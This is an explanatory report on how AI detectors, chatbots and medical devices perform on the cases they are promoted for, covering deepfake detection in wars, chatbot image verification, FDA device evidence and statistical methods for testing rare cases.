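Researchers can also overstate a detector's performance through their choice of threshold, the score above which it labels something fake. In studies of fake audio, they often choose the threshold after seeing the test scores, which a newsroom can't do with new recordings. Schäfer and Steinebach, in *Reality Check*, therefore tested five audio detectors with thresholds fixed in advance, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

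On an older collection of celebrity recordings, the best detector scored 91% with a threshold chosen after testing. It scored 65% with the obvious fixed threshold, a 50% probability, and 88% with a threshold carried over from a different set of recordings, so a careful developer could have avoided most of the loss. On SocialDF, a newer collection mostly from Instagram, no threshold raised the score above about 53%, because the detector could not separate the real recordings from the fakes.

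### Tests closer to war

All this evidence comes from social media in general, so we can only infer that the same detectors would do as badly on war footage. The inference is reasonable because war footage is usually compressed, noisy and reposted. Other researchers have built tests that include war.

For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected real news photographs of war, disasters, politics and other subjects, and generated matching fakes. They sent every image through platforms such as Telegram, WhatsApp and X two to six times. They also made versions by scanning or photographing printouts, and by photographing screens. The table shows the percentages of fakes and real photographs that some of the detectors labelled correctly, along with results for the general model GPT-4o and for people working without tools or internet access.

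| | Fakes, original | Fakes, reposted | Fakes, re-photographed or scanned | Real, original | Real, reposted | Real, re-photographed or scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98 | 1 | 2 | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 94 | 93 | 64 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| AIDE | 79 | 75 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 79 | 69 | 93 | 90 | 77 |
| People | 46 | 23 | 29 | 84 | 79 | 65 |

SAFE was the best of the 17 detectors at finding original fakes, and a buyer who looked only at those results would have chosen it. However, it was the worst at finding fakes that had been reposted. It scored 99% on reposted real photographs only because it labelled almost every reposted image as real. DRCT-ConvB's results hardly changed after reposting, which shows that a detector can be built to handle reposted images. AIDE's results were mediocre throughout but very steady.

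Reposting made 14 of the 17 detectors miss more fakes, but most of them still recognised real photographs about as well as before. In this test, a reposted fake therefore seems more likely to pass as real than a reposted photograph is to be labelled fake. GPT-4o was a partial exception because it labelled 23% of the re-photographed or scanned real images as AI-made.

People did badly at recognising fakes. Those who saw war, disasters and other sensitive subjects recognised 46% of the original fakes, compared with 65% for those who saw scenes of everyday life. Most of the detectors in the table were therefore more useful than an unaided person, even on altered images. But an investigator doesn't have to judge an image unaided, and can search for earlier copies of it.

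These results still don't measure performance on war images alone, because the detectors' scores combine them with images of six other subjects, including everyday life. The sensitive fakes also came from only two generators. The detectors had received further training on part of the dataset, so they would probably have done worse on an unfamiliar set of war images.

Video is harder still. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips covering ten subjects, including war. They used nine video generators to continue the scene from the first frame of each clip, which produced 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 in earlier tests on other material, but on these videos their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

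General AI models did a little better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63% when accuracy on real and fake clips counted equally. Liang and colleagues then altered the clips to imitate what happens when people share them. Detectors built by training language models for this task caught an average of 46% of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4% afterwards.

Many real war fakes may be easier to catch than the ones Liang and colleagues used, which were designed to be difficult. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, people spread fake videos of missile strikes "often with little attempt at realism", as anlen (2025) writes in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. Liang and colleagues also did not test dedicated commercial detectors. Their results are strong evidence that research detectors fail on careful fakes of crises,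 but weaker evidence about the detectors a news organisation could buy.

### WITNESS's casework

The most direct evidence about detectors in conflicts comes from WITNESS. Since March 2023, its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has connected journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts who analyse suspicious media.

In one case from Sudan's civil war, the experts received what appeared to be a walkie-talkie recording of commanders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors could not give a conclusive answer. Radio conversations often occupy different frequencies from the recordings used in training, so the detectors had not learned from audio like this. Their accuracy on such audio had not been measured, and the experts were right to report low confidence. In another Sudanese case, a tool could not process the local language.

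Detectors gave conflicting results on an image of a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier, which pro-Russian accounts had used to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. Analysts therefore had to trace related accounts and look for images in a similar style. But anlen and Wojciak (2025) note in *TRIED* that detectors are very accurate in favourable conditions. Their example, also from Ukraine, is a fake video of a former presidential adviser speaking directly to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise.

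Whether a detector can handle an image depends more on how the image was made and shared than on its subject. A fake meant to mislead people about a war can therefore be easy to detect if it imitates a formal address, while a real recording from the battlefield can be very hard to assess.

These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. People send the force material that simpler checks have already failed to resolve, so easy successes are probably missing. WITNESS also has an interest in drawing attention to failures because it campaigns for better detection tools, though its descriptions of what went wrong agree with the laboratory results.

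WITNESS's response was TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. Although called a benchmark, it is a checklist with no test set or scores. In it, WITNESS asks developers whether they tested the tool before release on varied material from real use, how it handles compressed files and noisy recordings, and whether it alerts users when their material falls outside its training. WITNESS also asks whether people with basic technical skills can use the tool, and says that marketing should not exaggerate accuracy. A developer could answer every question honestly and still have a detector that misses most fakes, so the checklist complements measurement but cannot replace it.

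### A photograph called AI-generated

In October 2023, the office of Israel's prime minister posted photographs that it said showed babies murdered and burned by Hamas. One showed a charred body. According to DW's *Fact check*, the influencer Jackson Hinkle claimed that the image was AI-made and offered a screenshot from a detector called AI or Not as proof. The New York Times reported in *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) that a post with such a screenshot had more than 21 million views before it was taken down.

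Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, found no signs of AI in the photograph, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. Several other specialists concluded that AI was probably not involved. AI or Not changed its finding to "inconclusive", explaining that the image was compressed and had been altered to hide identifying details. It said it had since refined the detector.

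News organisations and governments often blur photographs of the dead, and social media platforms compress almost everything. A detector that can't handle blurring or compression should warn users before it gives a verdict. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told The New York Times that the company did its best "to make sure that we are purveyors of the truth" but had also wondered whether it was causing more confusion.

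That promise is broad and does not mention war. Still, disputed images are the natural target cases for any detector offered to the public, because few people would pay to check an image nobody doubts.

The correction did not reach everyone who had seen the first result. An incident record at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is still titled *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023). According to its summary, detection tools had confirmed the image as fake. The summary is marked as AI-generated, and the OECD says the record does not represent its official views.

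Even a correct verdict would have shown only whether AI made the image, not who the dead person was or how they died.

### The harm of dismissing real evidence

A false alarm, in which a detector calls a real photograph fake, can do more damage in war than in many other uses of detection. If a detector misses a fake, other people may still expose it by finding the original or noticing an impossible detail. After a false alarm, people defending the photograph have to show that nobody manipulated it, which anlen and Wojciak describe as inherently harder. The photographer may be dead or in hiding, and the people responsible for an atrocity can use the detector's result to dismiss the photograph.

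Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. People can exploit it without a detector. In October 2023, some people claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, even though several sources had filmed it from different positions. But a detector's percentage score can make such a denial look scientific.

The share of a detector's alarms that are wrong depends on how many of the disputed images are fake. Suppose a newsroom uses the best commercial image detector from Deepfake-Eval-2024 to check 1,000 war photographs, 50 of which are AI-made. At a sensitivity of 71%, the detector flags about 36 fakes and misses about 14. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 10 real photographs, so more than a fifth of its alarms are wrong, although its precision in the test was 99%. If 500 of the 1,000 photographs were fake, only about 1 alarm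 in 70 would be wrong.

Disinformation researchers found relatively few AI fakes in the early weeks of the 2023 war, so the first calculation probably fits that period better. AI-made images were far more common in 2026, which should make an alarm more trustworthy, provided the detector can catch images from the new generators. Both calculations assume that the detector's false-alarm rate is no higher on compressed war photographs than in the test. The October 2023 case gives some reason to doubt this, but it involved only one photograph.

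### Chatbots asked to check war images

General chatbots were less clearly promoted for checking images. In 2025, AI companies were not advertising their image tools for fact-checking, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. OpenAI did encourage GPT-5 users to search the web with their images, and it marketed another model, o4-mini-high, as "great at visual reasoning". Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was not intended mainly for fact-checking either, but X lets people summon it beneath any post, so they were very likely to use it for that.

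DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified about 130,000 posts by Grok about the conflict over four days in June 2025, nearly half of them about misinformation and verification. One AI-generated video of a ruined airport had 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 questions about it. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

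Grok's answers improved once the correction appeared, and it cited the correction 67 times, so it was most useful after people had done the checking. But in more than 170 answers about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

Similar errors occurred in the war that began in February 2026. Grok attributed footage of a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026). It also identified photographs of the victims' graves as coming from Jakarta. When users asked in English about an AI-made video of falling missiles, Grok identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel. When asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza.

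Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words of the question. That would explain why the language changed the answer. He suggests asking a chatbot only to describe what is visible or read any text, not to judge whether an image is real.

DFRLab and ASL19 chose examples because they were prominent or wrong, so their findings do not give an overall error rate. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a more systematic test in 2025, published by CJR. It gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right in just over a quarter of its answers.

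That standard is strict, since an investigator can often manage without the photographer's name. The errors about authenticity are more worrying. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press, although it had appeared there.

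The chatbots often described a photograph in words and then searched for that description, which can fit many images. One of them confused a kitchen in Morocco after an earthquake with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. An ordinary reverse image search compares the images themselves and could find the published photographs in the test fairly quickly. It was the better tool for those photographs and is the right one to compare the chatbots with.

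A reverse image search can't find the source of a clip that nobody has published, but a chatbot can suggest a location from road signs, plants and buildings. CJR cites a Bellingcat investigation in which several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at finding locations. The Tow Center's test used only published photographs, so it did not measure this ability. A chatbot may be more useful to an expert with an unfamiliar clip than its score on that test suggests, as long as the expert checks the answer.

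Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested newer models in 2026 by asking them about claims it was about to publish articles on. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, several of them about the Iran war. Grok and a Gemini model treated a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT identified a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

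Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But by then Full Fact had published its own articles, and some models had corrected themselves by citing them. The retest therefore can't show how the chatbot performs in the first hours after a false image starts to spread, before a fact-check exists. OpenAI made the stronger objection that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, so part of the test may have measured whether the model could open a link.

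### Mapping destruction from satellites

Satellite images avoid many of these problems, since an investigator who gets them from a known operator already knows where and when they were taken. Investigators use AI on them for a different purpose, to find destroyed buildings across a whole city or country. The main difficulty is often that destroyed buildings are a small share of all the buildings examined.

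In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space Using Machine Learning*, Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to find destruction in high-resolution images of Syrian cities. Even in a heavily bombed city, most places in an image may be intact. If 3% of the buildings are destroyed, a detector with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags so many intact buildings that only about a third of its alarms are correct.

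Mueller and colleagues reduced such errors by combining predictions for neighbouring places and successive dates. This helps because shelling tends to damage several buildings close together, and a collapsed building normally still looks collapsed in the next image. A lone alarm that disappears a month later is probably a shadow or a parked lorry. But the method may also miss a real strike on an isolated house.

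The same detector's precision would be very different elsewhere. If 60% of the buildings were damaged, as in the worst-hit parts of Gaza, it would be about 96%. Across the whole of Ukraine, where most buildings are intact, it would be far lower than in the Syrian example. Precision in one war is therefore a poor guide to precision in the next, and a map of destruction needs separate checks in heavily damaged districts and in quiet ones.

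## How common is the mismatch across products?

There seems to be no published figure for how many AI products do badly, or remain untested, on the cases their makers advertise. To produce one, researchers would have to compare the cases each product is advertised as handling with the cases its developer tested. The large reviews of AI products mostly count studies or check marketing for a different kind of discrepancy.

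Most of these reviews cover medicine, where regulators publish lists of products and some of the evidence behind them. The lists leave out weather models, image detectors and general chatbots, so even a perfect review of the lists would not show how common the mismatch is across AI as a whole.

### Clinical studies of American devices

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. It recorded whether each device had a clinical performance study, which evaluates a device in a clinical setting. It also counted recalls and estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device, one that combines software with radiology hardware.

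| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled so far | Estimated one-year recall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

We can't tell how many devices have unmeasured target cases just by counting those without a study. Some of the 218 devices without one may not be promoted for any particular kind of patient, and developers may have tested others on stored scans that included plenty of target cases. The 505 devices with a study may also include some with unmeasured target cases. If a company advertises software for subtle strokes but tests it in a hospital on obvious ones, the device still counts as having a study.

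Recalls are not a good substitute measure either. Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but estimates for a typical device, adjusted for other characteristics, show a much smaller gap, and their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Companies also recall devices for many reasons, including electrical faults and bad labels. The most common problem Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices, affecting 12 of 43, concerned how people used them. Some of those users may have relied on a device for cases it handled badly, but the official problem codes don't record that.

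*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a second-hand account of the same 903 devices, makes the evidence look worse than it is. It reports that 24% had no clinical performance study and presents as a separate group another 44% whose studies were not public. The 44% is almost certainly the total for devices with no study and devices with no information. The article also reports that only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning they followed patients forward from the start of the study, and only 2% were randomised trials.

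Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered devices authorised up to December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered trials, and only 3 to trials whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to carry out daily activities. The title is a little too strong. The team looked for trials by following links on FDA summary pages and automatically searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, for product names, so they could have missed a trial that a company had not linked or that researchers had published without the product's commercial name.

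The 28 trials that measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for patient outcomes are more relevant here than trials of patient outcomes, provided they reported results for the target cases separately. A device could reduce deaths on average and still miss most of its target cases, and a trial could show that a device catches nearly all of them without counting deaths. Only 9 of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, usually by sex and age.

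Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that 42% of the heart-device trials excluded pregnant women, although doctors may use the same devices in obstetric emergencies. This leaves a gap in the evidence about the target population. The review did not record what the makers advertised, so we can't tell whether this is also a case of the mismatch.

### Marketing compared with clearance documents

In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-heavy devices, cleared between November 2021 and March 2022, with the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. They classed 15 devices (12.6%) as "discrepant" and 8 (6.7%) as "contentious".

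The study counted a discrepancy when a device's marketing mentioned AI and its clearance summary didn't, so 12.6% is not the rate of misleading promotion. For example, the maker of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain, advertised it as having "cutting-edge AI", while the FDA summary mentioned an algorithm but did not discuss AI. That difference doesn't show which patients the system works on. A device could pass the comparison because both documents mention AI, even if its developer had never tested it on the kind of patients shown in its brochure.

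The discrepancy rate also depends on which devices are counted. Of the 96 devices that passed, 52 didn't mention AI in either place, so they could hardly have failed. The 15 discrepant devices are about a quarter of the 59 whose marketing clearly claimed AI. A study of target cases would have the same problem with products whose makers don't promote them for any particular kind of case, and should report those products separately.

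Clark and colleagues also found some marketing nearly impossible to obtain, because companies asked potential buyers to request a demonstration first. Those private sales pitches may well contain the boldest promises, so a study of public web pages could underestimate the mismatch.

### European products and language models

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for evidence on 100 radiology products with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European requirements. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, followed this up with 173 products and papers published up to March 2023. They sorted the papers by whether they dealt with accuracy, with doctors' decisions and patients' health, or with wider social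 and economic effects. This is a sensible way to grade evidence, but a paper in any of these groups may include no target cases.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists the main intended use of 14 products beside the number of publications about each. CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, had four. Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for 124 different findings on chest X-rays and helps decide which patients a radiologist should see first, had three. Three papers might be enough if one of them tested all 124 findings separately, but they might also leave out the most urgent ones, and the count alone doesn't show which is the case.

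*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that developers mostly validate devices on data that resemble the training data. If that is right, many products' performance on unfamiliar cases is unmeasured. But the review takes this claim from earlier literature and does not count products.

Reviews of language models in medicine have mostly counted types of test. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* covered 142 studies, of which 53 (37%) used exam questions and 80 (56%) used ratings by medical professionals. Most of the rest combined the two. The earlier trial of chatbots with members of the public suggests that a model can do well on tidy descriptions, like those in exam questions, but not in conversation. However, the type of test doesn't show which cases were tested, since an exam may contain many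 emergencies and a panel of professionals may rate only answers about minor complaints. The review is also a poor guide to current products because the models were mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Psychologists have terms for this problem, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies them to language-model benchmarks. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of an ability. It has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of that ability. The test of the invented app Emergency Companion, which used only minor complaints, has face validity but lacks content validity for the advertised emergencies. A reviewer can't judge content validity here without knowing what the company advertised.

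### Famous failures are not a sample

Counting failures among known cases also doesn't show how common the mismatch is across products. Abulibdeh and colleagues, for example, cite the 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model to illustrate how algorithms fail in real use. The study is a fair illustration for the model's first version, but we can't infer from it how many other products fail in the same way.

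People don't choose products to audit at random. Google's earthquake alerts came under scrutiny after people in Türkiye said they had received no warning, and AI or Not drew attention when its verdict on a war photograph spread online. When a product works, journalists have little to write about and researchers have less reason to investigate it.

The mismatch can be much more or less common among audited products than among all products, because auditors don't choose products at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products do badly on the cases they are promoted for. Complaints lead auditors to 20 of those 50, and they examine only 10 of the other 950. They find the mismatch in two-thirds of the 30 products they audit, although the true rate is 5%. If 400 of the 1,000 products did badly, but most companies kept the evidence private and auditors again examined 20 bad products and 10 good ones, the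 published results would look the same even though the true rate was 40%.

Companies' own studies have the opposite bias. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and a company has little reason to publicise a bad result. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help, because nobody knows how strong either bias is. Hurricane forecasting is a rare exception, because every season the US National Hurricane Center scores the models it follows, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

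### A system tested on the hard cases it was promoted for

Some developers do test their systems on the advertised cases. Microsoft has promoted its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for medical mysteries, and tested it on cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* chose because they are difficult and instructive. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the company's announcement, reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of them, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

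*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which a single language model plays five doctors. Together they keep a ranked list of possible diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, limit costs and check for mistakes. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the information requested. When MAI-DxO commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published answer.

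This test included the target cases from the start but left out ordinary ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether the system's advantage would carry over to everyday medical conditions. They also couldn't measure how often it would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease, because none of the 304 cases involved a healthy patient.

A new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, added a set of more typical emergency department cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the journal's cases and 80% of the emergency department cases. Physicians scored 36% on the journal's cases when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 47% on the emergency cases. On this evidence, MAI-DxO does not handle its advertised cases worst. Its lead over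 physicians was larger on the hard journal cases (47 percentage points) than on the emergency cases (33 points).

The three-point difference between the system's own scores means little, because the two sets of cases differ in more than difficulty. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that the journal's cases are detailed teaching articles, whereas the others come from hospital records and read more like discharge summaries.

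The new study also made a fairer comparison. In 2025, the physicians could not look anything up and averaged 20%. In the 2026 results, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them. Allowing references reduces the system's advantage from about four times to what Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls "more than twice as accurate". The comparison still leaves out teams of specialists, to whom a general physician would normally refer such patients.

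Simulated cases have other limits. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible but made-up result. In the 2025 study, a panel of physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged 8 as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. But a real patient may forget a symptom, contradict an earlier answer or get worse while waiting for a scan. The published scores also include cases that developers could consult while building the system. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, since in 2025 the system did about as well on 56 recent cases that Microsoft had hidden from the development team.

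None of this measures whether patients would be better off. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), which implies much more than correct answers in a simulation. The company plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes reports that it has not given a start date.

Another *Science* paper from 2026 tested an OpenAI model, not MAI-DxO, on real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers selected the patients at random, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. This makes the result a much better guide to performance on the hospital's usual patients, although Medical Brief also quotes a warning that it does not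 show AI to be safe for routine clinical use.

### How to measure the rate

Researchers could apply the same idea to products, choosing them at random instead of waiting for a scandal. The FDA's list and the European register that Antonissen and colleagues used would supply medical devices. For other products, researchers would have to build lists from app stores, public contracts and trade catalogues. A random sample of 300 would be large enough to be useful. If 10% had the mismatch, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%.

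Researchers measuring the mismatch should not drop products that have little public evidence. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* began with 48 American devices for triage, detection and diagnosis and excluded two because their public summaries contained too little information. That is reasonable in a study of test design, but in a study of the mismatch it would remove some of the products that are most important to count.

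The coding could proceed as follows:

1. On a fixed date, researchers save each product's web pages, advertisements and sales brochures, requesting demonstrations where necessary. They record the version on sale, because an update can change the result.
2. Two people who see only this marketing write down the target cases independently. They may also decide that the product has none.
3. Two other people see only the test reports, with the product names and scores removed. They count the test cases of each type, using a list of types drawn up for all products of that kind, so they can't tell which type a particular company advertised.
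4. The researchers match the two sets of records and only then look at the scores. They ask companies for unpublished results on the target cases and record who refuses.

Blinding matters because a coder who knows that a tool missed half of all emergencies may be quicker to decide that its maker advertised it for emergencies. The researchers should also publish how often the coders agreed. Ren and colleagues, two of whom sorted safety notices by type of problem, reported a kappa of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure agreement, saying that they were mostly extracting plain facts such as sample sizes, but deciding what an advertisement promises takes more judgement.

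Much of the work with documents is feasible. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* linked the FDA's device list to the agency's decision summaries, and then to reports of recalls and harm.

The results need a minimum standard, which the researchers should set in advance for each kind of product, based on what people would use without it. Suppose the minimum sensitivity for a triage tool is 80%. A tool that catches 90 of 100 emergencies passes, because the confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. One that catches 9 of 10 has the same score, but its interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so its performance is still effectively unmeasured. For 300 products with clear target cases, the results might look like this invented example:

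| Performance on target cases | Products |
|---|---|
| Meets the minimum | 60 |
| Poor (below the minimum) | 30 |
| Unmeasured (no target cases, or too few to tell) | 210 |

The researchers should report the 30 mismatched products and the 210 untested ones separately. The mismatch rate would be 80% if every untested product were counted as a mismatch, and 10% if none were. The researchers should also record which products do worse on their target cases than on other cases, since a product can do that and still meet the minimum.

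Independent testers could narrow the range by testing a random 50 of the 210 unmeasured products on target cases. If 10 of the 50 did badly, the best estimate would be that 42 of the 210 are poor, making the total 72 of 300, or 24%. Allowing for chance in the choice of the 50, the share of poor products among all 300 would probably be between 18% and 33%.

Besides a rate per product, researchers should report a rate weighted by how many people use each product, because a failure in a chatbot with millions of users affects far more people than the same failure in a device that three hospitals have bought.

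## How can the target cases be tested when they are rare, dangerous or still to come?

Some target cases, such as a magnitude 7.8 earthquake or a heart attack, are missing from tests because testers can't produce them on demand. Testers can instead collect more past cases, stage safe imitations or follow a product closely once people are using it. Each method leaves something out, so it is best to decide what a test has to show before choosing how to run it.

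### Planning the test

Suppose the maker of the invented triage tool advertises it for heart attacks. A tester could plan the test in five steps:

1. Write down the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. "Helps in an emergency" can't fail a test, but "sends at least 95% of callers with heart attacks to hospital" can.
2. Define the target population. For the night line, this means everyone who phones at night, in real proportions, including callers who are drunk or are phoning for somebody else.
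3. List how the available test cases differ from those callers. They may be daytime calls, for example, or summaries by a nurse who had already asked the right questions.
4. Choose a design that removes the differences most likely to change the result, and write down those that remain.
5. Fix the pass mark and the comparator before anyone sees a score. The comparator might be the nurses who answer the phones now, judged on the same calls.

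The pass mark should also limit false alarms, because a tool judged only on the heart attacks it catches could pass by flagging every patient (the forecaster's dilemma). It should be set before testing, because a developer whose tool catches 91% of heart attacks can easily decide afterwards that 90% was enough.

The plan should also name the version of the product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study, because an update would mix the results of two versions. It also recommends that researchers state which users, tasks and settings their findings cover.

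### Correcting the mix of cases

Sometimes the available test set contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects this by counting some cases more heavily than others. The weight for a case of type x is:

weight = q(x) / p(x)

Here q(x) is the share of case type x in the target population, and p(x) is its share in the test set. The tester multiplies each case's error by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of cases. In this invented example, the test set contains 100 heart attacks, but too few of them occurred without chest pain.

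| | With chest pain | Without chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 80 | 20 |
| Missed by the tool | 4 | 10 |
| Share of test set, p | 80% | 20% |
| Share of real heart attacks among callers, q | 60% | 40% |
| Weight, q/p | 0.75 | 2 |
| Misses after weighting | 3 | 20 |

The tool missed 14% of the heart attacks in the test, but the reweighted estimate for real callers is 23%. The estimate assumes that the tool would miss the same share of each type on the night line as it did in the test. The tester also needs a source for how common each type is among real callers, such as hospital records of heart attack patients who had phoned first.

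The method fails if the test set contains no heart attacks without chest pain, because p is then zero and the weight, 0.4 divided by 0, is undefined. If the tool misses 5% of heart attacks with chest pain, its overall miss rate could be anything from 3% to 43%. A carelessly written program might skip the missing type and report 5%, which covers only callers with chest pain.

Having very few cases is nearly as bad. If only 2 of the 100 test cases lacked chest pain, those two would each have a weight of 20, and the result would depend mostly on whether the tool got them right. By a standard formula, the 100 cases would provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

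### Collecting extra target cases

A better solution is to oversample, which means deliberately putting more target cases in the test. The developer's original test of the triage tool had only 40 emergencies among its 1,000 cases. Suppose a tester instead draws 400 emergencies and 600 ordinary calls at random from a much larger archive. If the tool again catches half of the emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity narrows from 35–65% to 45–55%, although the test is no larger.

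Oversampling emergencies distorts the overall score, but the tester can correct this by weighting each type of call by its share of real calls divided by its share of test calls. Suppose a test of 1,000 calls includes 400 emergencies, and the tool is wrong about 200 emergencies and 12 ordinary calls. Its raw accuracy is 79%. In a service where 4% of calls are emergencies, each emergency has a weight of 0.04/0.4, or 0.1, and each ordinary call has a weight of 0.96/0.6, or 1.6. The weighted errors add up to about 39 per 1,000 calls, so the weighted accuracy is about 96%.

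Finding the extra emergencies is the hard part. At a rate of 4%, an archive must hold about 10,000 calls to supply 400 emergencies. If the tester counts only calls that ended with an ambulance, the test will miss emergencies that everyone overlooked. Checking a random sample of the remaining calls against later hospital records helps find these.

### How many cases are enough

If a tool catches all 59 emergencies in a test, and the emergencies are independent, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. A tool that misses 5% of emergencies has only about a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 in a row. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 emergencies without a miss, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

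These are minimum numbers, and a good product can easily fail such a small test. A tool that misses only 2% of emergencies has about a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 59. A test that allows one miss needs 93 emergencies to rule out a miss rate of 5%. The tester must decide in advance whether to allow a miss, because adding 34 cases after seeing the first one would make the test easier to pass than the stated confidence implies.

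The calculation also requires the cases to be independent. In the ChatGPT Health study, the 33 errors in 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, each with 16 slightly different variants. An interval that treats the responses as independent runs from about 40% to 63%. But if the product fails one variant of a vignette, it will probably fail others too. A common correction is:

effective sample size = number of responses / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

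Here m is the number of variants per vignette, and r is the correlation between their results. The correlation is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated cases and 1 if all variants of a vignette always give the same result. With 16 variants and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 64/13, or about 5. The interval then runs from roughly 18% to 84%, which is too wide to be of much use.

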